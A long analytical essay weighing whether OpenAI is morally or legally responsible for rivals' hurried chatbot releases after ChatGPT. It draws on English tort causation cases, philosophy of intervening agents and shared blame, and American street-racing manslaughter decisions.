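The leading English discussion of foreseeable wrongdoing is in the House of Lords' decision in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In 1962, three officers in charge of Borstal trainees (young offenders in custody) on Brownsea Island went to bed, despite orders to keep the trainees under control. Seven trainees escaped that night, took a yacht and ran it into another, whose owners sued the Home Office. Ruling before any trial, a majority of the judges held that the law allowed such a claim if the owners could prove their account.

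The Home Office argued that nobody can be liable for the wrong of another adult who is not their servant or agent. Lord Reid answered that the claim concerned the officers' own carelessness, when they knew it would probably lead the trainees to do damage of this kind, and not responsibility for what the trainees did. OpenAI's critics need the same distinction. They can judge OpenAI's launch in light of what Google was likely to do without treating Google's decision as OpenAI's own.

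Lord Reid, however, required more than foreseeability. A person who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning the big prize, but nobody would call winning a natural and probable result of buying the ticket. In his view, a later human act breaks the chain of causation unless it was "something very likely to happen". If it was, he did not think it mattered whether the act was innocent or criminal.

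One of the two authorities he relied on was the 1889 Scottish case *Scott's Trustees v Moss*, which is closer to the chatbot rush than any case about a stolen car. A promoter advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground. It came down on a neighbouring farm, and the crowd that had gathered to watch broke the fences and trampled the crops. The promoter argued that he had not wanted these people there and was not responsible for outsiders. The court allowed the claim to go ahead because anyone would have expected the crowd to rush into the field.

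The promoter put on a show, other people reacted to it, and a third party suffered. Like OpenAI, he gave nobody a tool for doing damage. But the court decided only that the farm's occupiers should have the chance to prove their case, and Lord Shand said that bringing a crowd together does not ordinarily make a person answerable for what the crowd does. Google also had weeks to think about Bard, whereas the spectators ran after the balloon in the excitement of the moment.

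The Borstal officers are an even weaker comparison. They had legal custody of the trainees, knew or should have known that the trainees would probably try to escape, and could have stopped them by staying awake. OpenAI had no power to stop Google from releasing anything.

Some lawyers thought Lord Reid's test was too demanding. Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, found it startling that he had replaced foreseeability with likelihood, and noted that he had cited few cases in support. But the next important decision made the test harder for claimants.

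### Why English judges ask for more than foreseeability

In October 1973, workmen replacing a sewer for Camden council broke a water main outside a house. The water washed away soil under the foundations, the walls cracked, and the tenant moved out. The owner, Mrs Lamb, was living in New York, and squatters broke into the empty house a year after the accident. Others followed in 1975 and stayed until 1977, burning the panelling and stealing the central heating. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), the council accepted liability for the original nuisance but refused to pay for the squatters' damage and theft, which came to nearly £30,000. The trial judge thought squatting had been foreseeable but not likely. All three Court of Appeal judges found for the council, each for a different reason.

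Lord Denning thought that Lord Reid's test would make people liable for far too much. A prisoner who escapes through a guard's carelessness is very likely to steal a car nearby, drive a long way, break into a house for clothes and carry on stealing. If likelihood were the test, the Home Office would have to pay every victim. Lord Denning preferred to treat the question openly as one of policy, and asked, "Whose job was it to do something to keep out the squatters?" He answered that it was Mrs Lamb's, and that she could have insured against the loss.

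Lord Justice Oliver kept Lord Reid's test but suspected it was too lenient. A reasonable person can always foresee that somebody *may* behave stupidly or criminally, because people do so every day. He suggested that a court might sometimes require "a degree of likelihood amounting almost to inevitability" before attributing a third party's act to someone who has no control over that party.

Lord Justice Watkins thought the squatters' damage was foreseeable but had an "instinctive feeling" that it was too remote. He listed what a judge should consider, including the nature of the later act, when and where it happened, who did it and with what intention, and who was responsible for preventing it.

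Lord Denning's approach favors OpenAI, because reviewing Bard was Google's job and nobody would have expected OpenAI to do it. His example of the escaped prisoner also shows a problem with blaming OpenAI for the acceleration of AI in general. If each company's launch makes the next one likely, a test of likelihood alone would make OpenAI responsible for every hurried chatbot released since.

Lord Justice Watkins's list is less favourable to OpenAI. The squatters arrived a year after the burst main and had no connection with it, whereas Google declared its "code red" within a month of ChatGPT's launch and because of it. Mrs Lamb could also have protected herself with better locks, but the people who used Bing chat in February 2023 had no control over how well Microsoft tested it.

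Even a very likely reaction may not leave OpenAI responsible. Lord Justice Watkins quoted Lord Reid's judgment in *McKew v Holland & Hannen & Cubitts* (1969), about a man who took an unreasonable risk with an injured leg and hurt himself again. Lord Reid observed that unreasonable conduct is often easy to foresee, but held that the person who caused the first injury does not have to pay for the harm such conduct causes. If the same approach applied here, OpenAI would be responsible for a sensible response by Google that happened to go wrong, but perhaps not for a reckless one. That seems strange, because the complaint about the rush is that it was reckless.

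The House of Lords returned to the subject in *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd; Maloco v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987). Littlewoods had bought a cinema in Dunfermline at the end of May 1976, intending to demolish it and build a supermarket. Young people got into the empty building and on 5 July started a fire that badly damaged a café and left a nearby church beyond repair. Neither the police nor the neighbours had told Littlewoods about earlier trespassers. The neighbours' claims against Littlewoods failed.

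The judges again gave different reasons. According to the case summary *Maloco v Littlewoods; Smith v Litlewoods*, Lord Mackay thought that the more unpredictable a kind of behaviour is, the more probable it must be before a court can call the resulting loss reasonably foreseeable. Lord Goff started from the rule that people have no general duty to prevent third parties from doing deliberate harm. He allowed exceptions, for example where someone has taken on responsibility for the victim, or has carelessly created a source of danger that third parties may foreseeably "spark off".

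The neighbours' lawyer had added one foreseeable possibility to another until a fire seemed probable. Lord Griffiths was suspicious of this argument, which reminded him of the fable of the prince who lost his kingdom for want of a horseshoe nail.

It is easy to make the same mistake about ChatGPT. For the launch to lead to bad answers from Bard, ChatGPT had to be popular, Google had to feel threatened, it had to release its own chatbot sooner, it had to cut its review to do so, and the missing review had to be one that would have caught the fault. Suppose, for illustration, that each step had a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all five would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, even though each step was likely. People looking back from 2026 know that most of these things did happen, so they will tend to overestimate how likely they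 looked in November 2022.

### Making matters worse

OpenAI's critics have a good answer to *Littlewoods*, which is that OpenAI acted, whereas Littlewoods only failed to act. English judges now regard that distinction as basic. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a UK Supreme Court case, police officers attended an accident on black ice, put out a warning sign, then took it away and left. Two drivers died in a collision on the same ice soon afterwards. The claim failed because the police had not left the road more dangerous than if they had never come. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a fire brigade was liable for the spread of a fire because it had turned off the building's sprinklers.

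The *Rushbond* case is a better comparison for OpenAI than the Dunfermline cinema. An architect visited the Majestic, an empty cinema in Leeds, on behalf of a possible tenant. He switched off the alarm and left the street door unlocked for about an hour while he looked round. The owner claimed about £6.5 million, alleging that an intruder came in during the visit and started the fire that destroyed the roof and interior later that day. The Court of Appeal let the claim go to trial because the architect had arguably made a secure building insecure.

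OpenAI also acted, by putting a product on the market, and the reports of a "code red" are evidence that this made competition more hurried. The rule about omissions therefore does not protect it. But the architect had the keys to the Majestic and disabled its alarm himself, whereas OpenAI only made it more tempting for Google to set aside a safety review that Google controlled.

### Ordinary and extraordinary reactions

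A different test comes from environmental law. A car company in Abertillery kept diesel in a tank in a yard that drained into a river. The company had run a pipe from the tank to a drum outside the protective wall, and the tap had no lock. In March 1995 an unknown person, possibly someone with a grudge, opened the tap, and all the diesel ran into the river. The company denied that it had caused the pollution, but the House of Lords upheld its conviction in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998).

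Lord Hoffmann set out the approach in five propositions, which the High Court reproduced in *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (2003). The company and the vandal may both have caused the pollution, so a court should not look for a single cause. If a third party's act contributed, the court should ask whether such acts are "a normal fact of life or something extraordinary". An ordinary act leaves the company responsible, even if the company could not have foreseen it happening to this particular tank. If the act was extraordinary, the court may find that the company did not cause the pollution.

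A rare event can still be ordinary. In the *Express* case, a tyre burst on a milk tanker, the debris broke a pipe, and about 4,000 litres of milk escaped, some of it into a brook. The judges accepted that such bursts are rare but still counted them among the ordinary events of running a lorry.

How much this test counts against OpenAI depends on how one describes what Microsoft and Google did. If they simply hurried to match a competitor's successful product, the test looks very bad for OpenAI, because few things are more normal in business. Releasing products against the warnings of people who had tested them is less ordinary, though perhaps not extraordinary. The legal test includes no rule for choosing between these descriptions, but the second, more specific one is fairer here because the complaint is about the reduced review, not the fact that Google and Microsoft competed.

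Lord Hoffmann's test also needs more argument before it can be applied to OpenAI, because the pollution offence did not require fault. Lord Hoffmann himself said that common-sense answers about causation differ "according to the purpose for which the question is asked", as the summary *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* records. In *Kennedy*, the heroin case, the House of Lords later denied that *Empress* had laid down general rules about causation. A strict rule gives businesses that store diesel a strong reason to fit locks, but it is a poor guide to how much criticism a company deserves.

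### Philosophers on causing other people's free choices

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg challenged Hart and Honoré in *Causing Voluntary Actions*, an essay in his book *Doing and Deserving* (1970). He argued that one person can cause another's fully voluntary act, and that the act's predictability matters more than whether it was voluntary. The more predictable an act is, voluntary or not, the less reason there is to treat it as breaking the causal connection between earlier acts and the outcome.

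Everyday speech supports Feinberg. If a shop offers a free television to the first ten customers, most people would say that the offer caused the queue, even though everyone in it chose to join. A shopkeeper can sometimes predict a queue almost as reliably as a kettle boiling, although Glanville Williams was right that people don't respond to reasons as a kettle responds to a stove. If the shopkeeper's offer creates a predictable queue that blocks a fire exit, the shopkeeper can hardly put all the blame on the customers.

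Michael Zimmerman made the moral argument in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985), rejecting the idea that a later agent's free act, simply because it is free, reduces the first agent's responsibility for the outcome. This contradicts Gewirth's principle of the intervening action. Two people might each want an enemy dead. One loosens a boulder above the enemy's house. The other tells a violent man where the enemy lives, and is just as confident of the result. It is hard to believe that the second person is less to blame merely because the plan depended on someone else's choice.

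The philosopher Blomberg has defended a similar view more recently, using characters from the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, expecting that Omar will probably take revenge. Omar could resist the desire but freely decides to kill Mouzone, and does. Blomberg thinks the law would clear Stringer of the killing because Omar chose it, but argues that Stringer can still be morally responsible for the death.

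That verdict is persuasive, but Stringer intended Mouzone to die, and both people in the boulder example also intended a death. OpenAI had no wish for Google to hurry. The philosophical argument therefore shows that a free choice does not always end responsibility, but it does not show that foresight alone preserves it. Feinberg's point about predictability comes closer to what OpenAI's critics need because it does not depend on intention. It does depend heavily on the factual question of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have expected in November 2022.

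### The CSET paper on what the launch set off

In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, published a paper that described the launch's effects. She wrote *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she worked. The paper is about "costly signals", statements or actions that are believable because the sender will lose something by going back on them. Governments use such signals to show that they mean what they say, and one of the paper's three case studies examines whether AI companies can do the same when they release language models.

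Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that the release of ChatGPT created a sense of urgency inside large technology companies, and that competitors tried to speed up or bypass their safety and ethics reviews. They gave Google's fast-track review as an example. They contrasted this with Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI that delayed its chatbot Claude. They took the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

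This is useful evidence that informed people, including a member of OpenAI's board, saw a connection between the launch and the rush. But "appeared to spur" is a cautious claim about an effect. The paper does not address whether OpenAI should have expected the corner-cutting, or whether Google's choice to cut corners reduced OpenAI's responsibility for it. Toner was also writing as a CSET researcher, not for the board. Anyone who cites the paper as a finding that OpenAI was to blame is adding their own moral premise.

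### The objection that competition is lawful

In each of these cases, the first actor had done something wrong before anyone else intervened, or at least the claimant said so. The decorator left a door unlocked, and the officers went to bed. OpenAI's defenders can say that launching ChatGPT was ordinary competition and not wrong.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of competition in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He accepted that whoever succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, but he thought it better for everyone that people pursue their aims undeterred by such losses. He thought society should step in only when someone wins by means that harm the general interest if allowed, namely fraud, treachery and force, none of which OpenAI used against Google.

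In the English case *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Reid gave competition as one reason why the ordinary principles of negligence do not automatically extend to economic loss, because it involves "traders being entitled to damage their rivals' interests by promoting their own".

The objection easily answers any complaint about Alphabet's fall in market value, but it is weaker against the complaint about users. Mill and Lord Reid were discussing the losses of competitors, who entered the contest hoping to win. The users of Bing and Bard were not competing with OpenAI. A company may be entitled to beat its rivals and still have to consider how the contest affects other people, just as someone racing on a public road has to consider pedestrians.

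Mill himself thought that a generally lawful act could be unacceptable in some settings. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* he wrote that a newspaper may freely print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law may punish a person for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The example shows that a foreseeable reaction can make an otherwise innocent act wrong. But it sets a higher standard than mere provocation, because Mill's speaker is inciting the mob, and OpenAI did not incite Google to do anything.

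### What a duty not to set off a race would require

To answer the objection, OpenAI's critics have to show that it had a duty not to set off a race, or at least to take reasonable care to avoid one. They cannot base this on a general duty to avoid making competitors hurry. Every successful product puts pressure on other companies, and some will respond with careless work. If that were enough to make a launch wrong, a toy maker would have to keep a popular toy off the shelves in case a competitor produced a dangerous copy.

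A narrower duty is more plausible. It would apply when the reaction was likely and would endanger outsiders who could not judge the risk for themselves, and when the first company could have reduced that risk without giving up most of its product's benefit. The last condition matters because a duty of care requires precautions, so critics should be able to say which ones OpenAI should have taken. One possibility is a smaller release with a waiting list, like Microsoft's. This might not have calmed Google, because the people who got in would have found the technology just as impressive.

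In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. For OpenAI, B includes what the public would have lost from a delay and what OpenAI would have failed to learn from its users. P is the probability that competitors would cut their reviews because of the launch. L should include only the *additional* harm from those cuts, because Google and Microsoft would probably have released imperfect chatbots eventually.

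Critics might also argue that OpenAI accepted a special duty. In its 2018 charter, the company said it was concerned that the late stages of AI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. This resembles Lord Goff's exception for people who take on responsibility for others, and it makes OpenAI easier to accuse of hypocrisy than a toy maker. But the charter was about systems far more powerful than ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not promise anything to the users of other companies' chatbots by publishing its concern about races.

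Hand's formula gives different results for different harms. For bad answers from Bing and Bard, L was fairly small, since most of the recorded harm was embarrassment, distress and misinformation that users could check. Even a high probability of a rush might not have justified withholding ChatGPT from millions of people. For the acceleration of AI as a whole, L could be enormous, so even a modest probability would justify considerable caution. The case for a duty is therefore strongest for this harm, but its connection with OpenAI is also the hardest to establish, because it has the most free decisions between it and the launch.

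## The view that OpenAI and its rivals can each be fully responsible

Some philosophers think that one company's blame does not reduce another's. Suppose OpenAI owed the public some care not to set off a race and failed to take it, and that Google and Microsoft behaved worse. Many people would infer that OpenAI deserves little blame because most of it belongs to the other two. These philosophers think that inference misunderstands blame. In their view, Google may deserve severe criticism for releasing Bard too early, and OpenAI may deserve just as much criticism for prompting that release as it would if Google had been blameless.

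### The pie fallacy

In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), Michael Zimmerman denied that an agent's responsibility for an outcome ever shrinks because other agents are also responsible. People who say that several agents "share" responsibility seem to make the mistake of picturing a pie of fixed size, in which each agent's slice gets smaller as more agents join in. Zimmerman also denied that a later act reduces the first agent's responsibility merely because it is free.

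Alex Kaiserman calls this mistake the "pie fallacy" in *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021). He holds that a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them. Someone else can change those facts, as when B drugs A and A then injures somebody in an uncontrollable fit of violence. A is not responsible in that case because A had no control, rather than because B is guilty.

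In Kaiserman's simplest example, an assassin shoots a man, and the bullet kills him. Now suppose that a second assassin fires at the same moment, and that either bullet would have been enough to kill the man. The first assassin has done just what he did before, with the same intention and the same effect. If responsibility for a death came in a fixed amount, he would now have less of it, and a murderer could reduce his guilt by bringing an accomplice.

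Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about a variation in which the victim is so hardy that it takes two bullets to kill him, though neither assassin knows this. Zimmerman thought each assassin was as responsible as if he had acted alone. Any shot kills only under certain conditions, such as the absence of a bulletproof vest, and he saw no reason to treat this case differently because one of the conditions was another person's act. Kaiserman replies that the second bullet is a cause of the death, while the missing vest is only part of the background. He concludes that the man who fired the first shot is less responsible, because that shot only contributed to the death.

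This is a good objection, and it applies to OpenAI, because its launch could not have caused any bad answers from Bard without a decision by Google. But the reduction in OpenAI's responsibility does not depend on Google's guilt. In Kaiserman's example, the first assassin would be no more responsible if the other gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by itself.

Kaiserman makes the same point about intervening acts. A man plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. Another of the victim's enemies happens to walk by and relights it, and the bomb kills the victim. The man who planted the bomb seems less responsible than if the fuse had burned down as he intended. He seems equally less responsible if lightning relights the fuse, which suggests that the passer-by does not relieve him of any guilt, since lightning cannot take over anybody's guilt. Kaiserman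 argues that the man is less responsible because planting the bomb and lighting the fuse was not enough, in the circumstances, to cause the death.

Whether an act was enough to bring about an outcome depends on what we treat as background. Kaiserman thinks people usually treat whatever is normal or proper as background. When a passenger jumps from a recklessly driven vehicle, fearing for his life, and breaks his leg, people hold the driver fully responsible because the passenger had no reasonable alternative.

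This is also the weakest part of his account. To apply it to the rush, one has to decide whether Google's hurried release was a normal response to ChatGPT, or one to which Google had no reasonable alternative. OpenAI's critics and defenders already disagree about that. Kaiserman accepts that two people can agree on all the causal facts and still disagree about what caused a harm, because they differ over what to treat as background. So his argument rules out the defence that Google's guilt leaves no blame for OpenAI, but it doesn't settle how responsible OpenAI was.

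Another objection is that responsibility does get weaker as it spreads through a group. Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, uses the term "dilution principle" for the view that each member of a group is responsible in proportion to their causal contribution, and he describes this view as "natural". The principle need not treat responsibility as a pie to be divided among the contributors. On this principle, a company whose act had little effect on a harm bears little responsibility for it, whether or not the other contributors did anything wrong.

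The pie fallacy can also lead us to understate the responsibility of whoever acts second. Kaiserman imagines a villain who sends a runaway trolley towards ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it onto a track where it will kill only one. The bystander has the same reason to divert the trolley as if it had run away by accident, so he is equally responsible for the death, although he may deserve praise for saving the ten. Similarly, Google is no less responsible for Bard because the pressure came from OpenAI, since Google would have faced much the same choice if a small start-up had launched ChatGPT.

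"Fully responsible" may still be too strong for OpenAI. Blomberg compares the case in which Stringer tries to get Omar to kill Mouzone, by telling Omar who murdered the person Omar loved, with one in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself. If both plans have an 80 percent chance of success, he argues, Stringer is equally to blame for the killing either way. Omar can be fully to blame as well, since "fully" does not mean "solely". But Blomberg makes this argument for people who intend the result. He thinks that someone who brings about another person's wrongdoing through recklessness or negligence is also to blame for it, though less than fully. Nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted Google to cut its safety review, so its critics can claim at most that it was careless, which on Blomberg's account would make it less than fully to blame. This reduction depends on OpenAI's own state of mind,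 so it would apply even if Google had done nothing wrong.

### What each wrongdoer owes, and how they split the bill

Compensation, unlike blame, has to add up to a fixed amount. Courts have long handled this through joint and several liability, under which each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole loss and the wrongdoers then settle shares among themselves.

Suppose two companies carelessly let chemicals into a river, and the mixture kills fish worth $100,000 on a farm downstream. Neither chemical would have done any harm alone. Under the rule, each company owes the farmer the full $100,000. The farmer can collect from either, but no more than $100,000 in all.

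Suppose the farmer collects everything from Company B. Company B then asks a court to make Company A contribute, and the court decides that Company A was 70 percent at fault and Company B 30 percent. Company A pays Company B $70,000, so Company B ends up paying $30,000. If Company A has gone bankrupt, Company B pays the whole $100,000, and the farmer loses nothing.

Each company owes the farmer the full $100,000 value of the fish. These debts add up to $200,000, but a single payment of $100,000 satisfies both. The 70 and 30 percent shares affect only how the two companies split that payment between themselves. Company B could not pay the farmer only $30,000 on the ground that Company A was more at fault.

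People who say that Google "absorbed" OpenAI's blame make roughly the mistake that Company B would make. When asked whether OpenAI has to answer to the public for what it did, they give a percentage. That would help if OpenAI and Google were dividing a bill, but it does not show that OpenAI owes the public any less.

Many American states have restricted this rule, so that in some cases a defendant owes only its own share of the damages and the victim bears the risk that another defendant cannot pay. In choosing whether to restrict the rule, a state decides who should bear the unpaid share, and it can choose either way without changing its view of how badly each defendant behaved.

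There is also a practical reason not to divide blame the way damages are divided. Dillbary (2013), in *Tortfest*, gives the example of four bystanders, any of whom could prevent a $100 harm by spending $60. If the law makes all four liable and divides the damages equally, each expects to pay only $25, so none will spend the $60. If blame were divided in the same way, a technology company could reduce its blame for rushing by joining a race that already had many competitors.

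### When one racer dies

The closest legal analogy to the rush is street racing. When two drivers race and one crashes, a court has to decide how responsible the other driver is, even though that driver hit nobody.

In an early case, *Commonwealth v. Root* (1961), two men raced at night on a rural Pennsylvania highway, at 70 to 90 miles per hour where the limit was 50. Root was ahead and in his own lane. The other driver, who had proposed the race, tried to pass him, crossed the dividing line and hit an oncoming truck head-on. The passing driver died, and a jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Jones wrote that the other driver's fatal swerve "was not forced upon him by any act of the defendant".

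Jones thought that criminal law should require a more direct cause than tort. A truck driver's employer may have to compensate a child who walks round a double-parked truck and into the path of a car, but nobody would call the truck driver guilty of manslaughter if the child died. Jones added that Root would have escaped liability even under the tort rule. A person who carelessly creates a danger is no longer liable if someone else sees the danger and then causes an accident by an independent act of negligence.

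Justice Eagen dissented. He called the dead man's attempt to pass "a natural reaction to the stimulus of the situation" and said that the majority had quoted only half of the tort rule. Under the other half, both people are liable if the one who acts later notices the danger too late to avoid an accident. This disagreement mattered a great deal to Root, whose rival may have had only seconds to pull back, but it matters less to OpenAI. Google had weeks to consider the risks of Bard and could still have waited, which helps OpenAI under either version of the rule.

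A Florida court cleared another surviving racer in *Velazquez v. State* (1990), which Open Casebook's *The General Part* reproduces. Isaac Velazquez and Adalberto Alvarez agreed to race a quarter of a mile and finished safely. Alvarez then turned his car round without warning and sped back towards the start, where a guardrail separated the road from a canal. He reached about 123 miles per hour, and Velazquez followed at about 98. Neither could stop. Alvarez flew over the canal and died on the far bank, while Velazquez landed in the water and swam to safety.

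The court accepted that Alvarez would not have died if Velazquez had refused to race. But it held that Velazquez was not the legal cause of the death, because Alvarez had in effect killed himself and nobody had forced him. It relied on an Oregon judge's remark that in such cases "the issue is not causation, it is responsibility".

### When the crash kills someone outside the race

The Florida judges then said that Velazquez *would* have been guilty if Alvarez had hit and killed an oncoming motorist. They cited *Jacobs v. State* (1966), in which a Florida court had upheld a racer's manslaughter conviction after another car in the race collided with a motorist who was not racing.

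This comparison is the best legal support for the view that several parties can each be responsible. Alvarez drives just as freely and recklessly whether the person who dies is Alvarez himself or a motorist. If his free choice were enough to end Velazquez's responsibility, it would do so in both cases. On this reasoning, Velazquez was protected because Alvarez had chosen to take the risk that killed him, a choice the motorist had not made.

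Other courts have also held racers responsible for harm to outsiders:

- In Maryland, Jaime Pineta raced a man named Chicas along Georgia Avenue at 70 miles per hour or more. Chicas hit a car that was turning left and killed both people in it. A jury convicted Pineta on two counts of manslaughter, for which he received concurrent eighteen-month terms, mostly suspended, as Alpert (1993), in *Pineta v. State*, records. The appeal court upheld the convictions, although Pineta had not touched the victims' car.
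- In Illinois, Jason Carroll crossed into the oncoming lane on a curve and hit a car carrying Robert and Mary Clausen, who were seriously injured. Carroll and his two passengers died. Ryan Chapman, who had allegedly been racing him, was somewhere behind. A trial judge ended the claims against Chapman, but in *Clausen v. Carroll* (1997) the appeal court sent them to a jury. Carroll's estate had already paid out all of his car insurance, so any further compensation had to come from Chapman.
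- In Iowa, Matthew Sulgrove lost control while racing Michael McFadden through Des Moines in 1980, and struck a car carrying six-year-old Faith Ellis. She and Sulgrove both died. McFadden's car touched neither of the others, but a judge convicted him of involuntary manslaughter for both deaths.

McFadden argued on appeal that Sulgrove had been driving recklessly before they met and would have crashed anyway. OpenAI could make a similar argument about Microsoft, which was testing GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. In *State v. McFadden* (1982), Justice Allbee wrote that the evidence was enough to show the race had made a difference. Witnesses saw McFadden repeatedly block Sulgrove's attempts to pass, and then saw the two cars travelling side by side at 70 to 75 miles per hour.

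The trial judge in the Iowa case gave three separate grounds for convicting McFadden. Two made him answerable for Sulgrove's crime, because he had helped Sulgrove or had joined him in an illegal race. The third was that McFadden's own recklessness had caused the deaths. Allbee explained that only the third ground could cover Sulgrove's death, since the crime consists of killing "another person" and Sulgrove could not have committed it against himself. OpenAI's critics have no evidence that OpenAI helped Google or joined it in anything, so they need a version of the third ground, which means showing that OpenAI's own conduct was careless and contributed to the harm.

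Courts disagree about whether a racer's own death should be treated differently. Allbee rejected the Pennsylvania court's approach, reasoning that requiring both recklessness and foreseeability is enough to prevent unjust convictions. In Maryland, Salmon (1995) also rejected it in *Goldring v. State*. James Goldring and Robert Hall had spent a day at a racetrack that closed before they could race each other, so they raced on a narrow country road with 50 to 75 people watching. Hall lost control, and he and two bystanders died. Salmon refused to hold that Goldring had caused the bystanders' deaths but not Hall's.

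Even so, Goldring's sentences were very unequal. He had to serve ten years for one bystander and five for the other, but only eighteen months for Hall. The opinion does not explain the difference, but it is what one would expect if the trial judge thought Hall was partly responsible for what happened to him.

### Alphabet's loss and the public's

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value. In Pennsylvania or Florida, the racing cases would count against blaming OpenAI for this loss, because it fell on a rival that chose to compete and chose how to do it.

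The stricter cases from Iowa and Maryland do not change this. Courts there held a racer responsible for a rival's death because criminal law protects everyone's life, including that of a foolish person. No similar rule protects a company's share price from competition.

Alphabet's shareholders are harder to classify because they had no part in the decision to announce Bard. They resemble passengers in a racing car, and courts have treated such passengers differently. The Supreme Court of Oregon cleared a racer of manslaughter after a passenger in the other car died, because it regarded the passenger as a willing participant. In the Illinois case, the court allowed the families of Carroll's two passengers to pursue Chapman for damages. But unlike a passenger in a car going 80 miles per hour, a shareholder can usually get out at any time by selling, and people who buy shares in a technology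 company accept that a competitor may embarrass it.

Harm to the public is different because the public was not competing with anyone. A person who believed a false answer from Bard most resembles the oncoming motorist. Users who joined the waiting list for Bing chat are more like the people who came to watch Goldring and Hall, since they knew they were trying something new. Goldring's lawyer argued that the spectators' presence showed the race had not seemed reckless, but the court upheld his convictions for their deaths. Users' curiosity about a new product is likewise a poor reason to say they consented to weaker safety review, especially when neither company had told them it was hurrying.

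The distinction therefore helps OpenAI defend itself over the largest financial loss, but not over the harms that critics care about most. For those harms, it removes one defence, that the person who suffered had chosen to take part, but it does not prove that OpenAI was responsible.

### Racers usually agree to race, and they break the law

OpenAI had no agreement with Google, and releasing ChatGPT was not an offence. Both differences weaken the analogy, though not equally.

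Agreement is central to many of the racing cases. The Illinois court relied on section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers liability for someone else's wrong. A person is liable if they acted together with the wrongdoer or under a common plan, if they gave substantial help or encouragement to conduct they knew was a breach of duty, or if they gave substantial help while breaching a duty of their own. The court saw a drag race as a joint venture in which all the drivers encourage one another.

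None of this describes OpenAI and Google. They put competitive pressure on each other, but OpenAI did not plan Bard's release with Google or help with it. Microsoft fits better because OpenAI supplied the model for Bing chat, which is certainly substantial help. But that help would count under section 876 only if OpenAI knew that Microsoft was breaching a duty, or if supplying the model was itself a breach. OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about releasing Bing too soon, which may suggest that it knew of the danger, but a warning hardly counts as encouragement.

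However, an explicit agreement is not always necessary. In *Frederick Henry Hensen, Jr. v. State of Maryland* (Krauser, 2000), three drivers played follow-the-leader for five miles, weaving through traffic at up to 100 miles per hour. One of them, Mark Eppig, crossed the median and killed Geraldine Wu. Frederick Hensen argued that nobody had agreed to race and that he had fallen behind by the time of the crash. He also wanted the judge to tell the jury that a driver who hits nobody is guilty only if he was racing. The appeal court upheld his conviction. It said that racing had never been a necessary element of the crime and that the jury had to decide whether Hensen's own driving showed a reckless disregard for life.

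That gives some support to OpenAI's critics, because it means competitors can be responsible without making a deal. But the three men left together, stopped at the same red light and took off again when it turned green. They understood what they were doing, whereas OpenAI could not be sure in November 2022 that Google would respond at all.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that the chatbot race involved nothing illegal, while every racer in these cases was already doing something dangerous and forbidden before the crash. Under the Iowa Legislature's *§707.6A, Homicide and Related Crimes*, anyone who unintentionally causes a death while drag racing now commits a specific felony. Without serious fault in the first driver's own conduct, such a case tends to fail. In *State v. Sutton* (2001), Justice Neuman reversed a conviction for aiding and abetting vehicular homicide because the facts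 could not support it, and cited an earlier ruling that breaking a traffic rule does not by itself establish recklessness, even if somebody dies.

A fairer comparison might be a driver in an impressive new car who overtakes another at a lawful speed. The other driver, stung, accelerates to 100 miles per hour and hits a cyclist. Nothing in the racing cases would make the first driver responsible, even if he knew that some people hate being overtaken. If he had overtaken outside a school, knowing that the other driver always responded this way, people might well criticise him, but they would have to explain what was wrong with overtaking there. OpenAI's critics likewise have to explain what was wrong with its conduct, because in the racing cases a traffic law had already settled that question.

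### Whether OpenAI ever left the race

A racer who withdraws may have a defence. Kevin Hart tried this defence after racing his Corvette against a Lamborghini on a suburban street in New York in 2001. The Lamborghini's driver, Michael Vasipolli, crossed the yellow line to pass a slower car and hit an oncoming vehicle. Vasipolli and the oncoming driver, Glen Jacofsky, died, and a jury convicted Hart of manslaughter for both deaths.

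Hart said that he had dropped out of the race before the crash. In *People v Hart* (2004), the judges of the Appellate Division, Second Department, treated this as a question of fact for the jury, which had heard conflicting testimony, and saw no reason to overturn its answer. They did not define withdrawal, but they said that the jury could reasonably have concluded that Hart started the race, and that he did not need to commit "the final, fatal act" to be responsible for the deaths.

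In the Iowa case, Allbee said a racer might withdraw by stopping or slowing to a normal speed. If the rival notices this and still chooses to drive recklessly, that choice may count as an intervening act. Allbee treated withdrawal as a factor in deciding whether the first racer caused the crash, not as a complete defence.

OpenAI did little in the winter of 2022–23 that Google could have recognised as slowing down. It kept ChatGPT online, and in January it announced Microsoft's new investment. It did hold back GPT-4 for months of safety work, which is the best evidence of its restraint. But it published its account of that work in March 2023, five weeks after Google had announced Bard, so Google could not have slowed down in response. Microsoft did know about the delay, since it was helping to test the model, and it put GPT-4 into Bing anyway. If withdrawal reduces OpenAI's blame at all,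 it does so only for Microsoft's decision.

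## How people assign blame when a second person chooses to act

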